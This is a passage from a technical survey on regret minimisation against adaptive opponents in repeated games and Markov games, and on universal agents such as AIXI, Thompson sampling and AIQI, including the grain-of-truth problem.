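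Two copies of Follow or Explore usually ended in mutual defection. In Stag Hunt, where hunting a stag together is best for both players but hunting it alone is worst, they learned to cooperate in almost half of the runs. Flexibility gives no guarantee in either game, because a learning opponent's behaviour can depend on everything it has experienced.

### Repeated policy regret

The guarantees so far compare the agent with a fixed list of experts. Liu, Ozdaglar and colleagues (2026), in *Regret Minimization with Adaptive Opponents in Repeated Games*, compare it with a whole class $\mathcal{C}$ of strategies that may react to the history and also change over time. Let $\pi_t$ and $\nu_t$ be the strategies that the agent and its opponent use in round $t$. In terms of rewards, the agent's repeated policy regret is

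$$\max_{\hat\pi_{1:T}\in\mathcal{C}}\;\mathbb{E}^{\hat\pi_{1:T}}_{\nu_{1:T}}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T}r_t\Big]-\mathbb{E}^{\pi_{1:T}}_{\nu_{1:T}}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T}r_t\Big].$$

The comparison keeps the opponent's strategies fixed but lets its moves change. If the competitor $\hat\pi$ defects in round 5, the opponent's later moves respond to that defection. This is the regret of Section 1 with a restricted set of competitors. The policy regret of Section 4 allows only competitors that play the same action in every round.

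Liu and colleagues illustrate the difference with a prisoner's dilemma in which each player gets 0.6 for mutual cooperation and 0.2 for mutual defection. A lone defector gets 1 and a lone cooperator gets 0. Two players who both use tit for tat cooperate throughout and get 0.6 per round. Yet each has an external regret of $0.4T$, because external regret is calculated as if the other player would have kept cooperating with a constant defector. Any agent whose external regret grows more slowly than $T$ must defect in almost every round, and two such agents each get about 0.2 per round.

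Under repeated policy regret, a competitor that defects gains 0.4 in that round. If it cooperates again in the next round, it loses 0.6, and if it keeps defecting, it loses 0.4 in each later round. Defecting therefore gives a net gain only in the last round, so mutual tit for tat has a regret of 0.4 however long the game lasts.

Low repeated policy regret does not imply cooperation. If both players always defect, neither could have earned more against the other's strategy, so both have a regret of 0. The new measure no longer penalizes cooperation, but it does not favor cooperation over defection. Liu and colleagues prove that, under conditions on the players' memory, if all players have low repeated policy regret, then repeating their strategies in a cycle gives an approximate equilibrium. In this equilibrium, after any history, no player can gain much by switching to another strategy that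 changes slowly over time.

### What the players must forget

An agent can keep repeated policy regret low only if both the competitors and the opponent are restricted. Liu and colleagues use the guessing game to show why competitors must be restricted. A competitor that can change freely between rounds can guess the opponent's whole sequence correctly, which no agent can match (Section 4). The competitor's total change over time must therefore grow more slowly than $T$.

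This restriction is not enough if the competitor remembers the entire history. Such a competitor can tell the round number from the length of the history and look up the right guess in a fixed table. It then guesses every round correctly without ever changing its strategy.

Limiting how many rounds the opponent's strategy can look back does not solve the problem. Grim trigger, for example, needs to look at only the last round. It cooperates if both players cooperated in that round and defects otherwise. After the agent's first defection, grim trigger defects, and its own defection then causes it to defect in the next round, and so on forever. The memory bound of Section 4 does exclude grim trigger, because that bound limits how long the agent's actions can affect the agent's losses.

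An agent could handle grim trigger by never defecting, so the proof by Liu and colleagues uses an opponent for which the agent cannot know the right opening. The game is a prisoner's dilemma in which the opponent has two extra moves, $M_1$ and $M_2$, and it unfolds as follows:

1. In round one, the opponent plays $M_1$ or $M_2$.
2. In round two, it copies the agent's first move if it played $M_1$, and does the opposite if it played $M_2$.
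3. From round three on, it repeats its own previous move.

Someone who knows the agent's policy can choose between $M_1$ and $M_2$ so that the opponent defects forever with probability at least one half. The agent then earns at most 2.5 points per round on average after round one. A competitor that always cooperates would have earned 3 against $M_1$, and one that always defects would have earned 4 against $M_2$. The regret therefore grows linearly, even though the opponent remembers at most one round and the competitors ignore the history.

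Liu and colleagues avoid this problem by requiring exponentially decaying memory. Consider any two histories that agree on their last $L$ rounds. For some $\gamma<1$, the probabilities $p$ and $p'$ of the same action after these histories must satisfy

$$1-\gamma^{L+1}\;\le\;\frac{p}{p'}\;\le\;\frac{1}{1-\gamma^{L+1}}.$$

With $\gamma=0.5$, events more than three rounds ago can change the probability of a move by at most about 7%, and events more than nine rounds ago by about 0.1%.

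For $L=0$, the condition compares arbitrary histories, so an action that is possible after one history must be possible after all of them. This excludes exact tit for tat, which cooperates with probability 1 after cooperation and 0 after defection. The next table also includes versions of tit for tat and grim trigger that make the wrong move 10% of the time. "Flexible" refers to the experts "always cooperate" and "always defect".

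| Opponent | Looks back only one round | Has a memory bound (Section 4) | Flexible | Exponentially decaying memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tit for tat | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Grim trigger | Yes | No | No | No |
| Tit for tat with errors | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Grim trigger with errors | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |

Errors make grim trigger forgiving, because accidental cooperation can restart mutual cooperation. The influence of an old defection then fades without ever reaching zero, which satisfies an exponential decay condition but not a strict memory bound.

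Liu and colleagues describe exponential decay as "almost necessary". They prove that some opponents with unrestricted memory defeat every agent, but not that every opponent outside the condition is unlearnable. Exact tit for tat is outside the condition, and the strategic experts algorithm still learns to cooperate with it. Raman Arora and colleagues had extended policy regret to games in 2018. According to Liu and colleagues, that extension excluded tit for tat for a different reason, because it assumed that the opponent's strategy hardly depends on recent moves.

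### Three algorithms and Stag Hunt

Even with these restrictions, repeated policy regret is hard to minimize. The probability of a history is a product of the strategy's probabilities in successive rounds, so the total loss is not a convex function of the strategy. An algorithm that improves the strategy in small steps may therefore get stuck at a suboptimal strategy. Liu and colleagues propose three ways to address this problem.

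Their first algorithm assumes access to an oracle, a subroutine that can optimize non-convex functions. In each round, it adds random noise to the past losses and uses the oracle to find the best strategy. It restarts at regular intervals to keep up with changing competitors. If the competitor's strategy changes by at most $P_T$ in total, the regret is of order $T^{4/5}P_T^{1/5}$, apart from errors due to the oracle and to ignoring old history. An efficient oracle may not exist, so this result mainly shows that the available information is enough to achieve this regret.

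Another option is to minimize local regret, which adds up the gains from changing the strategy in one round at a time. Local regret is linear in each such change, so ordinary gradient descent works. But minimizing it can miss improvements that require several changes together. Suppose an opponent cooperates only after two cooperative moves in a row, and the agent always defects. Cooperating in any single round would lower the agent's reward, so the agent has no local regret, even though sustained cooperation would give it a much higher reward.

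The third algorithm minimizes repeated policy regret itself, but the opponent's strategy must also change slowly. It treats the last $M$ rounds of play as the state of a game and chooses how often each combination of state and actions should occur in the long run. The average loss is linear in these frequencies. The frequencies also depend on the opponent's strategy, which the agent learns only after each round, so the algorithm then corrects them. Average regret falls below $\varepsilon$ once $T$ exceeds the order of $\Delta_T/\varepsilon^4$, where $\Delta_T$ is the total change in the strategies of the opponent and the competitor. With two players and two actions each, there are $4^M$ states.

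The proofs for the first two algorithms require $\gamma\le 1/8$ in a two-player game. The opponent can therefore react very little, and tit for tat would qualify only if it made the wrong move in nearly 47% of rounds. The third algorithm instead requires that all players have a memory of $M$ rounds and give every action some minimum probability, so it can handle tit for tat with 10% errors. All three use the opponent's past strategies, including how it would have responded to histories that never occurred. An agent that sees only the opponent's moves does not have this information.

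Liu and colleagues ran experiments in which two players minimized local regret in Stag Hunt. Each player received 1 if both hunted stag and 0.5 if both hunted hare. If only one hunted stag, that player received 0.1 and the other 0.8. They ran the game 10,000 times from random starting strategies, with 100,000 rounds per run and memories of one, two or three rounds. They report that the players converged more often to hunting stag together, the better of the two equilibria. The experiments did not test repeated policy regret itself, and each player faced only another copy of the same algorithm.

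### Opponents that respond to whole policies

*Minimax-Optimal Policy Regret in Partially Observable Markov Games* adds a hidden state that changes with both players' actions and that each player observes only in part. The game lasts $T$ episodes of $H$ steps each. The opponent responds to the agent's last $m$ policies (Section 4), so the agent's environment depends on its own policies.

The state resets at the start of each episode, which limits the damage from traps. An opponent that plays grim trigger within an episode and starts again in the next is allowed, because one wrong move can hurt the agent only until the episode ends. An opponent that punishes a wrong move in all later episodes is excluded, because its memory has no bound.

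The opponent's response must also vary smoothly with the agent's policy. The paper defines this condition using the predictions the opponent could make about the agent's next action, based on the opponent's own observations, if the opponent had so far played a fixed reference strategy. If two policies lead to predictions that differ by $\delta$, the opponent's action probabilities may differ by at most $L\delta$ for some constant $L$. The reference strategy avoids a circular definition, because the opponent's real behaviour already depends on the agent's policy.

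Section 1's predictor, which cooperates with the same probability as the agent, satisfies the condition with $L=1$ if it observes all moves. A predictor that cooperates only when this probability is at least 0.99 violates it, because a tiny change in the policy can reverse its response. Without smoothness, an opponent could reward one exact policy but no similar ones, so the agent would learn nothing from near misses. The paper cites a 2025 counterexample by Sang and Nguyen-Tang showing that, without such a condition, low policy regret can be impossible even against an opponent with bounded memory.

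The agent has to learn about the world and the opponent from the same observations. The paper separates the two by splitting each step into two operations. The first depends only on the world and gives the possible next situations for each action the opponent might take. The second weights these situations by the probability of each action, which depends only on how the opponent responds to the agent's policy. When the agent changes its policy, only the weights change, so earlier data about the world remain useful.

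This works only if any two candidate worlds that differ in a way that matters produce measurably different observations within a fixed number of steps.

The algorithm proceeds in epochs:

1. It collects all models of the world and the opponent that fit the past data nearly as well as the best-fitting model.
2. It picks the policy that promises the highest reward under any of these models.
3. It plays this policy for $m-1$ episodes and discards the data, so that the opponent's response can settle.
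4. It continues with the same policy for up to $2^e$ episodes in epoch $e$, but stops as soon as the data refute the model that recommended it.

The early stop is essential. The paper constructs a case that meets all its assumptions but in which the same method with a fixed schedule has an expected regret of at least $T/4$. With the early stop, policy regret is at most of order

$$H\sqrt{\bar\beta_T\,d_E\,T}+mH\log T,$$

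up to logarithmic factors. Here $\bar\beta_T$ reflects how poorly a model may fit and still remain a candidate. The Eluder dimension $d_E$ measures, roughly, how many policies in a row can each expose an error in some model that fitted all the earlier data.

The $\sqrt T$ rate is better than the $T^{2/3}$ rate that Section 4 gave as the best possible for bandits with bounded memory. The two results are compatible because the bandit environment could change its losses arbitrarily from round to round, while in the Markov game the world and the opponent's response rule stay fixed, so the agent can keep using old data.

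The paper proves the lower bound using an opponent that has only one action and a world whose state is revealed. The agent chooses among $d$ routes, one of which gives a reward slightly more often than the others, and every algorithm has regret of order at least $\sqrt{d_E T}$ in some such world. This is an ordinary bandit problem, so the difficulty comes entirely from random rewards. The upper and lower bounds agree in their dependence on $T$ and $d_E$, but they don't settle how the unavoidable regret depends on the episode length $H$ and the memory $m$.

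The paper also covers opponents whose memory fades by a constant factor $\gamma$ per episode instead of ending after $m$ episodes. The agent then needs a longer settling period after each change of policy, of about $\log(2T)/(1-\gamma)$ episodes. For $\gamma=0.9$ and $T$ of one million, this is about 145 episodes.

Choosing the policy in the second step may be intractable, since planning with a hidden state is hard even when the agent knows the model. The guarantee also depends on realizability, meaning that the agent's models must include both the true world and the opponent's true rule for responding. The expert algorithms did not need this assumption.

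## Universal agents and the learning of arbitrary environments

A designer could try to satisfy realizability by making the agent's hypotheses include every environment that a computer could simulate. Marcus Hutter did this in 2000 with AIXI, a mathematical definition of an agent with unlimited computing power.

### How AIXI chooses its actions

AIXI's hypotheses are all the environments whose probabilities a program can compute. (Strictly, the class also includes some whose probabilities a program can only approximate from below.) Tit for tat and grim trigger are among them, and so is any other opponent strategy that a computer could follow. Each environment $\nu$ has the prior weight $2^{-K(\nu)}$, where $K(\nu)$ is the length in bits of its shortest program, so simple environments count for more. The weighted sum is the mixture

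$$\xi(o_1\dots o_t\,\|\,a_1\dots a_t)=\sum_{\nu}2^{-K(\nu)}\prod_{i=1}^{t}\nu(o_i\mid h_{i-1}a_i).$$

AIXI is the policy with the highest expected discounted reward in this mixture:

$$\pi^{\mathrm{AIXI}}=\arg\max_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}^{\pi}_{\xi}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{\infty}\gamma_t r_t\Big].$$

The discount weights $\gamma_t$ have a finite sum. A common choice is $\gamma_t=\gamma^t$ for some $\gamma$ below 1. The value of a policy at a given history is its expected discounted reward from then on, divided by the sum of the remaining weights, so it is a weighted average of the reward per round.

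Suppose the shortest program for always defect is four bits shorter than the one for tit for tat. Always defect then starts with sixteen times the weight, but a single cooperative move by the opponent rules it out. The relative weights of tit for tat and grim trigger stay the same as long as AIXI cooperates, because both predict the same moves. AIXI has no separate rule for exploration. It tries an unfamiliar action only if, according to the mixture, the expected benefit of the information outweighs the reward it expects to lose by trying the action.

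Shane Legg and Hutter proposed measuring an agent's intelligence by its expected reward across all computable environments, weighted by simplicity. AIXI has the highest possible score by definition. Neither AIXI nor the measure is computable, as *From AGI to ASI* (2026) points out. Leike's thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, proves the stronger result that no algorithm can produce a series of guesses that always settles on AIXI's next action. Ties cause the difficulty because an algorithm can approximate the values of two actions ever more closely without determining whether they are equal. If any action within $\varepsilon$ of the best is acceptable, an algorithm's guesses can eventually settle on one, although there is no general way to tell when they have.

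*Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) replaces the sum of rewards with a utility function on whole histories. To ensure that an optimal policy exists, the paper requires this function to be continuous, which means that a long enough initial part of a history determines its utility almost exactly. A discounted sum of rewards is continuous, but a long-run average is not, because the rewards in any finite number of initial rounds have no effect on it.

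### Environments that forgive mistakes

AIXI's class of environments includes the heaven-and-hell environments of Section 1, so no agent can have low regret in every environment in the class. Ryabko and Hutter therefore look for narrower classes that have a self-optimizing policy, meaning one whose long-run average reward is the best possible in every environment in its class.

Section 1 introduced their two conditions. A recoverable environment keeps the best upper limit of the average reward attainable after any history, and a value-stable one also allows fast recovery. To state the second condition exactly, let $r^*_i$ be the expected rewards of a policy that plays optimally from the start. After any history $h_k$ of $k$ rounds, there must be a policy $p$ whose rewards $r^p_i$ over the next $n$ rounds satisfy

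$$\mathbb{P}\Big(\sum_{i=k+1}^{k+n}\big(r^*_i-r^p_i\big)>d(k,\varepsilon)+n\varepsilon\;\Big|\;h_k\Big)\le\varphi(n,\varepsilon).$$

Here $d(k,\varepsilon)$ is the reward lost in recovering from $k$ bad actions, and it must grow more slowly than $k$. The probability $\varphi(n,\varepsilon)$ of falling further behind must have a finite sum over $n$ and must not depend on the history. Arora, Dekel and Tewari remark that their memory bound (Section 4) serves the same purpose as rapid recovery.

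Ryabko and Hutter prove two theorems:

- Every countable class of value-stable environments has a self-optimizing policy.
- Every countable class of recoverable environments has a policy whose average reward comes arbitrarily close to the best upper limit infinitely often, although it may drop in between.

Tit for tat is value-stable. An agent that starts cooperating after any number of defections falls at most 3 points behind one that always cooperated, so $d=3$ and $\varphi=0$. Grim trigger is not even recoverable, because one defection lowers the best long-run average from 3 to 1. If grim trigger makes the wrong move 10% of the time, as in Section 5, it becomes value-stable. No matter how often an agent has defected, once it returns to cooperation it waits about ten rounds for the opponent to cooperate by accident. More generally, Ryabko and Hutter show that a Markov decision process with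 finitely many states is value-stable if some policy visits every state infinitely often.

An endless row of slot machines shows how recoverability differs from value-stability. In each round the agent plays the current machine, moves up by one machine or moves down, and moving earns nothing. If only the first machine pays and each downward move covers one machine, an agent that has moved up $k$ times needs $k$ rounds to return. This environment is recoverable but not value-stable. If a single downward move always leads back to the first machine, the environment is value-stable whatever the machines pay.

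Ryabko and Hutter also offer a weaker goal for environments with traps, in which the agent only has to match the best average attainable after the worst possible history. Against grim trigger, that average is 1 point per round, which the agent can achieve by always defecting.

### Exploring without losing the average

Ryabko and Hutter (2006), in *Asymptotic Learnability of Reinforcement Problems with Arbitrary Dependence*, had already proved the first theorem by constructing a self-optimizing policy. If all environments in the class are deterministic, the policy works through a list of them as follows:

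1. Take the first environment that fits the history as the working hypothesis, and play optimally for it until the average reward is close to what it predicts.
2. Pick an environment that promises a higher average, and play optimally for that one instead.
3. If the higher rewards fail to appear, discard this alternative and choose another. If they do appear, return to the working hypothesis, get closer to its predicted average, and test the alternative again.
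4. If the working hypothesis stops fitting the history, replace it with the next environment that fits.

The agent cannot switch between the same two environments forever. If its rewards kept reaching the higher average, the working hypothesis would be false, because no policy can achieve that average in the environment it describes. The true environment therefore becomes the working hypothesis after finitely many changes.

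The agent continues to explore after that, and value-stability limits how much reward it loses by doing so. If the alternative were true, an agent that began the attempt after $k$ rounds would lose at most about $d(k,\varepsilon)$ in reaching the rewards available under it. Once the agent has lost noticeably more, it can give up the attempt. Since $d(k,\varepsilon)$ becomes negligible compared with $k$, these attempts lower the average reward by less and less.

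In a stochastic environment, an unlikely history does not rule out a hypothesis, so the policy discards an environment when the probability that environment assigns to the history becomes too small compared with the probability under a mixture of all environments in the class. The construction is far from practical, because the agent must know the best average and the functions $d$ and $\varphi$ for every environment on its list. The theorem also gives no rate of convergence.

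### How far the conditions are necessary

Ryabko and Hutter show that the requirement that the reward lost in recovering from $k$ rounds grow more slowly than $k$ cannot simply be dropped. Their example is a list of environments $\nu_0,\nu_1,\nu_2,\dots$ with two actions, $a$ and $b$. Action $a$ always gives reward 1, and in $\nu_0$ action $b$ always gives 0. In each other environment $\nu_s$, action $b$ gives 2 if the agent has played $a$ at least $s$ times and its longest unbroken run of $b$ exceeds its total number of $a$'s, and 0 otherwise. Making up for $k$ rounds of $a$ therefore takes about $k$ rounds of $b$.

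To find the bonus in $\nu_s$ for every $s$, an agent has to keep attempting longer and longer runs of $b$. At the end of each successful attempt, $b$ makes up more than half of the agent's actions so far. In $\nu_0$ those actions earn nothing, so the agent's average reward repeatedly falls below one half, although always playing $a$ would have earned an average of 1. Therefore, no policy is self-optimizing for the whole list.

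Without $\nu_0$, however, the list has a self-optimizing policy, because an agent that knows a bonus exists can search until it finds one. Value-stability is therefore sufficient for learning but not necessary. Ryabko and Hutter left open which condition would be both necessary and sufficient.

The class must also be countable, or satisfy some other restriction. In the guessing game, each fixed sequence of symbols is a value-stable environment, but there are uncountably many sequences, and no agent can learn them all (Section 4).

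### Priors that stop AIXI from exploring

Hutter proved in 2002 that a Bayesian agent, which maximizes expected reward under a mixture of environments as AIXI does, is self-optimizing if some policy is self-optimizing for its class of environments. Leike's thesis notes that this theorem has caused great confusion, because it matters which policy generates the history. The theorem shows that the Bayesian agent learns from its own experience only if other policies approach the best value from the histories that the Bayesian agent produces. Such policies exist if the agent considers only the finite-state processes described above and its planning horizon keeps growing. AIXI also considers environments with traps, so the theorem does not guarantee that AIXI learns from its own experience.

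In 2015 Jan Leike and Hutter showed that the mere possibility of traps can keep AIXI from exploring. For any computable deterministic policy $\pi$, they give every environment a twin that behaves identically while the agent follows $\pi$ but gives reward 0 forever after the first deviation. Their "dogmatic prior" moves all but a fraction $\varepsilon$ of each environment's original weight to its twin. With rewards between 0 and 1, the expected value of deviating from $\pi$ is at most $\varepsilon$, so AIXI follows $\pi$ as long as it expects a value above $\varepsilon$ from doing so.

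Suppose a Bayesian agent considers only opponents in the prisoner's dilemma. A dogmatic prior adds a twin of each opponent, which plays the same moves until the agent cooperates and gives it 0 points per round from then on. With $\varepsilon=0.1$, the twins have 90% of the weight. No policy earns more than 5 points per round, so cooperating even once has an expected value of at most 0.5 points per round. Defecting earns at least 1, so the agent always defects. Against tit for tat it earns about 1 point per round instead of 3. More data do not help, because each opponent and its twin play the same moves as long as the agent defects.

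If the true environment is in the agent's class, the value the agent expects from its own policy converges to the actual value. It therefore correctly predicts that defecting will earn one point per round, but it never finds out what cooperation would earn.

AIXI's prior depends on program lengths, which depend on the programming language. For predicting computable sequences, the choice of language matters little, because changing it changes the bound on the number of errors by only a constant. No comparable result can hold for AIXI. Requiring a short translation between languages does not exclude dogmatic priors. With $\varepsilon=0.1$, a program in the original language needs only four extra bits to run in the language that produces the dogmatic prior, and the reverse translation is also short if $\pi$ is simple. Leike wrote in his thesis that he knew of no satisfactory definition of a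 natural programming language that would settle the matter.

Whether AIXI has the highest intelligence also depends on the choice of prior. If the agent and the intelligence measure use different priors, AIXI's score can be arbitrarily close to the lowest possible. Hutter also showed that AIXI is Pareto optimal, meaning that no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. This result is trivial because every policy is Pareto optimal in the class of all computable environments. If a rival policy does better in some environment, the two policies must choose differently at some point, and one can construct another environment that favours the original policy's choice there, so that the rival does worse.

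### What asymptotic optimality demands

Asymptotic optimality is a less subjective goal. In every environment of the class, the gap between the best value still attainable and the value of the agent's policy must go to zero over time, in one of three senses.

| Sense | What goes to zero |
|---|---|
| Strong | The gap itself, with probability 1 |
| In mean | The expected gap |
| Weak | The average gap over all rounds so far, with probability 1 |

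Researchers had conjectured that AIXI was asymptotically optimal in the strong sense, according to *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025). Laurent Orseau disproved this for the class of all computable environments, and his proof works for every prior.

In Orseau's environment, a safe action gives a reward of 1/2. The other action starts a long detour that gives no reward and then leads back to the start. Later detours take up a larger share of the agent's planning horizon, so the value of starting one approaches zero. If AIXI took infinitely many detours, the value it expects when starting one would also approach zero, because it learns to predict its own rewards. But the weight of the true environment never falls below its prior value $w$, so AIXI can always expect at least $w/2$ from the safe action. At some point, it therefore stops taking detours. If the detour later leads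 to a permanent reward of 1, AIXI never discovers this, and its value stays 1/2 below the optimal value.

Orseau calls this the "good enough effect". The Bayesian agent in Section 5 that never learned to cooperate with the strictest opponent failed for a similar reason.

More exploration does not fully solve the problem for deterministic agents. Tor Lattimore and Hutter proved in 2011 that no such agent is strongly asymptotically optimal across all computable environments. An agent that stops exploring can miss a later change in the environment, while one that keeps exploring for whole planning horizons loses a fixed amount of value each time it starts a detour that turns out to be worthless.

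Asymptotic optimality also gives an agent no reason to avoid traps, because the gap measures only how far the agent falls short of what is still attainable. Once an agent has defected against grim trigger, always defecting reduces the gap to zero. An agent that aims for asymptotic optimality in every computable environment even has to try the traps, since any of them might lead to a reward.

### Optimistic agents

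Sunehag and Hutter (2012), in *Optimistic Agents are Asymptotically Optimal*, replace AIXI's average over hypotheses with the most favourable hypothesis. For a finite class of deterministic environments, their agent selects the environment in which it could achieve the highest value and plays optimally for it. When an observation contradicts this environment, the agent selects again from those still consistent with its observations.

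After finitely many contradictions, the selected environment predicts everything the agent observes. The agent then receives the promised value, and no remaining environment promises more. Since the true environment is among those remaining, the agent plays optimally from then on, even if it has selected the wrong one. The number of rounds in which the agent's value is more than $\varepsilon$ below the best is at most

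$$|\mathcal{M}|\,\frac{\ln\!\big(1/(\varepsilon(1-\gamma))\big)}{1-\gamma},$$

where $|\mathcal{M}|$ is the number of environments and values are plain discounted sums of rewards between 0 and 1. For three environments, $\gamma=0.9$ and an $\varepsilon$ of 1% of the highest possible value, this is 138 rounds.

Suppose a patient optimistic agent knows that its opponent plays always defect, tit for tat or grim trigger, but not which one. The agent opens with cooperation, because cooperating with either of the last two would earn it 3 points per round. If the opponent defects, the agent switches to defection. Otherwise it cooperates forever and never learns whether the opponent is playing tit for tat or grim trigger.

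If the class also contains grim trigger's inverted twin from Section 1, an optimistic agent opens with defection, because against the twin that would earn it 5 points per round. If the opponent is actually grim trigger, the agent earns 1 point per round from then on. The theorem still holds, because no strategy could earn more after that first move.

For a finite class $\mathcal{M}$ of stochastic environments, the agent excludes an environment once the history's probability under that environment falls below a fraction $z$ of its highest probability under any environment in the class. With probability at least $1-z(|\mathcal{M}|-1)$, where $|\mathcal{M}|$ is the number of environments, the agent eventually comes within any chosen $\varepsilon$ of the best value and stays there. For ten environments and $z=0.001$, this probability is at least 99.1%. Sunehag and Hutter extend the result to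 some infinite classes, such as certain Markov decision processes with a fixed number of states, but not to all computable environments.

### Thompson sampling

Thompson sampling, which William Thompson proposed for bandits in 1933, works for all computable environments. The agent draws one environment at random according to its current weights and plays optimally for it. It draws again after an effective horizon, which is the number of rounds that contain all but a small share of the remaining discount weight.

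Leike's thesis proves that this agent is asymptotically optimal in mean in any countable class that contains the true environment. To see roughly why, suppose the agent draws a wrong environment. If it expects more reward under that environment than it actually receives, the shortfall is evidence against that environment. If it expects too little, it may learn nothing for now, but it will sometimes draw the true environment, and the higher rewards it then receives are evidence against the wrong one.

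Thompson sampling can also escape the dogmatic prior. In the prisoner's dilemma example, the original opponents still have 10% of the weight, so the agent sometimes draws tit for tat and cooperates for a while. The first positive reward after it cooperates rules out every twin. But if one of the twins is the true environment, the agent gets no reward once it has cooperated.

The guarantee does not hold in the strong sense. Suppose that a two-step detour gives no reward, but for each $k$ there is a hypothesis under which it starts to give reward after round $k$. No amount of data rules out all of these hypotheses, so the agent draws one or another of them infinitely often. Halfway through the detour it would do better to turn back, but it continues with the plan for the hypothesis it drew. Its value falls short of the optimum by the same amount each time, although this happens less and less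 often.

Thompson sampling can also earn little reward early on. For example, suppose a slot machine has one arm that pays slightly less than 1 and $n$ other arms, one of which pays 1 while the rest pay nothing. The agent doesn't know which arm pays 1. A Bayesian agent plays the safe arm if its payoff is close enough to 1, whereas Thompson sampling tries about $n/2$ arms on average before it finds the best one.

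Lattimore introduced an alternative, BayesExp, in 2013. This agent normally acts like AIXI, but it explores for a full effective horizon whenever it could gain enough information about its environment. It is weakly asymptotically optimal if the horizon grows more slowly than time.

Asymptotic optimality in mean also implies that average regret goes to zero, provided the environment is recoverable in Leike's sense, which differs from Ryabko and Hutter's. Leike's definition requires past mistakes to have a shrinking effect on the best attainable value. Against tit for tat with $\gamma_t=\gamma^t$, one defection lowers this value by $3(1-\gamma)$ whenever it occurs, so the condition fails. The condition holds if the effective horizon keeps growing, because one lost round then matters less and less. The proof also requires the horizon to grow more slowly than time, as it does with $\gamma_t=e^{-\sqrt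 t}/\sqrt t$.

With a suitable discount, a Thompson sampler that considers all computable environments, including those with traps, has vanishing average regret if the true environment is recoverable, even if others it considers are not. This guarantee therefore holds against tit for tat but not against grim trigger.

### A universal agent without a model of the environment

All the agents so far choose their actions by reasoning about possible environments. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (Kim and Lee, 2026) introduces AIQI, an agent that instead predicts the discounted reward that will follow each possible action. It acts at random with a small probability $\tau$, and otherwise picks the action with the highest prediction. Its hypotheses are rules for predicting these rewards, and it weights each rule by its past success.

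AIQI can check a prediction only after the rewards of the next $H$ rounds have arrived. It therefore rotates among at least $H$ predictors, so that the results of each one's earlier predictions are available before its next turn.

For any $\varepsilon>0$, suitable settings make AIQI strongly asymptotically optimal up to $\varepsilon$, so with probability 1 its gap to the optimal value eventually stays below any given level above $\varepsilon$. Lattimore and Hutter showed that no deterministic agent can achieve this if $\varepsilon$ is below 1/4. Randomness helps because a policy's value averages over the agent's future random choices. A small chance of exploring lowers this average only slightly, whereas a deterministic agent's value drops by the full loss from exploring whenever it starts to explore.

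With $\gamma=0.9$ and $\varepsilon=0.1$, the proof requires $\tau$ to be at most 0.001. At $\tau=0.001$, an AIQI agent that has learned to cooperate still defects by accident about once in 2,000 rounds. An accidental defection reduces its reward only slightly against tit for tat, but permanently ends cooperation against grim trigger. The guarantee still holds in that case because always defecting is then the best remaining policy.

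AIQI learns the value of an action by assuming that whoever produced the data will also choose the later actions. This works when the agent learns from its own play, because its predictions and its policy improve together. When it learns from another agent's play, it may never find the best policy, and Kim and Lee prove that it is not self-optimizing in such cases. The same proof method shows that Self-AIXI, an agent that models both its environment and its own behaviour, is asymptotically optimal up to $\varepsilon$ once it explores at random. An earlier proof for Self-AIXI relied on unjustified assumptions.

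Realizability is more demanding for AIQI than for AIXI. AIQI's hypotheses must include the true distribution of its future rewards, which depends on its policy and therefore on the hypotheses themselves. AIXI avoids this circularity as long as its environment is computable, but faces a similar problem when the environment contains another AIXI, because AIXI is not computable and so is not in its own hypothesis class.

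## Environments that contain equally powerful agents

AIXI is not in its own hypothesis class (Section 6), and enlarging the class does not obviously help. Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016) observe in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* that a Bayesian agent usually has to be more powerful than the environments it considers. Realizability then fails by construction whenever the environment contains an agent as capable as the learner.

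An agent has a grain of truth if it gives positive prior probability to the strategies the other agents use. The grain of truth problem is to find a large class of strategies that also contains the best replies to beliefs about that class.

### Why the best reply escapes the class

In matching pennies (Section 5), the matcher scores 1 if the two coins show the same side, and the evader scores 1 if they differ.

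Suppose the matcher gives a positive weight to each evader strategy in a class $\mathcal{P}$ and combines them into a mixture $\xi$. It maximizes only its chance of winning the current round, so it shows the side that is more likely under $\xi$, or heads if there is a tie. Let $d$ be the evader strategy that computes the same forecast and shows the opposite side from the matcher. This strategy wins every round, so it is the best reply to this matcher.

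But $d$ cannot belong to $\mathcal{P}$. If it did, with weight $w$, the mixture $\xi$ would give the first $t$ moves of $d$ a joint probability of at least $w$ for every $t$. However, $\xi$ gives each of these moves a probability of at most one half, so their joint probability is at most $2^{-t}$, which eventually falls below $w$. For $w=0.001$, this happens after ten rounds.

An evader with a grain of truth about this matcher learns to forecast its moves and ends up playing like $d$. The matcher then has no grain of truth about the evader. Adding $d$ to the class changes the mixture and therefore the matcher's forecasts, so the evader's best reply changes again. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* describes the same loop for two agents that take turns adding each other's latest strategy. To solve the problem, a class must be a fixed point, meaning that it already contains the best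 replies to beliefs about itself.

### Which opponents can be learned at which level

The diagonal argument also shows that a forecaster must be uncomputable to learn every computable opponent. For any computable forecaster, some program runs it and does the opposite of what it predicts.

A forecaster with a halting oracle, which determines whether any ordinary program stops, can learn to predict any opponent that runs a deterministic ordinary program. The forecaster goes through a list of all programs that map histories to moves. In each round, it finds the first program that has reproduced all the opponent's past moves and will produce a next move, and predicts that move. Every mistake eliminates a program, so if the opponent's program is number 500 on the list, the forecaster makes at most 499 mistakes. But an opponent that also has a halting oracle can defeat this forecaster, and learning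 to predict such opponents requires a stronger oracle.

Michael Brand and David Dowe studied iterated matching pennies in 2016 and found an asymmetry between the two players. Suppose a program shows heads by halting and tails by running forever. A matcher that knows the evader's program can run that program and halt if it halts. An evader would have to halt exactly when the matcher's program runs forever, which no program can do in general. If each program runs the other, neither halts, so both show tails and the matcher wins. Brand and Dowe proved that the matcher has a winning strategy even when it must learn from the evader's past moves. But their result helps only the matcher and does not give both players best replies to each other.

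### What a grain of truth achieves

Some small classes do contain their own best replies. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, let $g_n$ cooperate until round $n$ or until the opponent defects, whichever comes first, and defect from then on. With $n=\infty$ this is grim trigger. A patient agent that is sure it faces $g_{10}$ does best by playing $g_9$, which defects from round 9. Whatever weights an agent gives to these strategies, its best reply is one of them.

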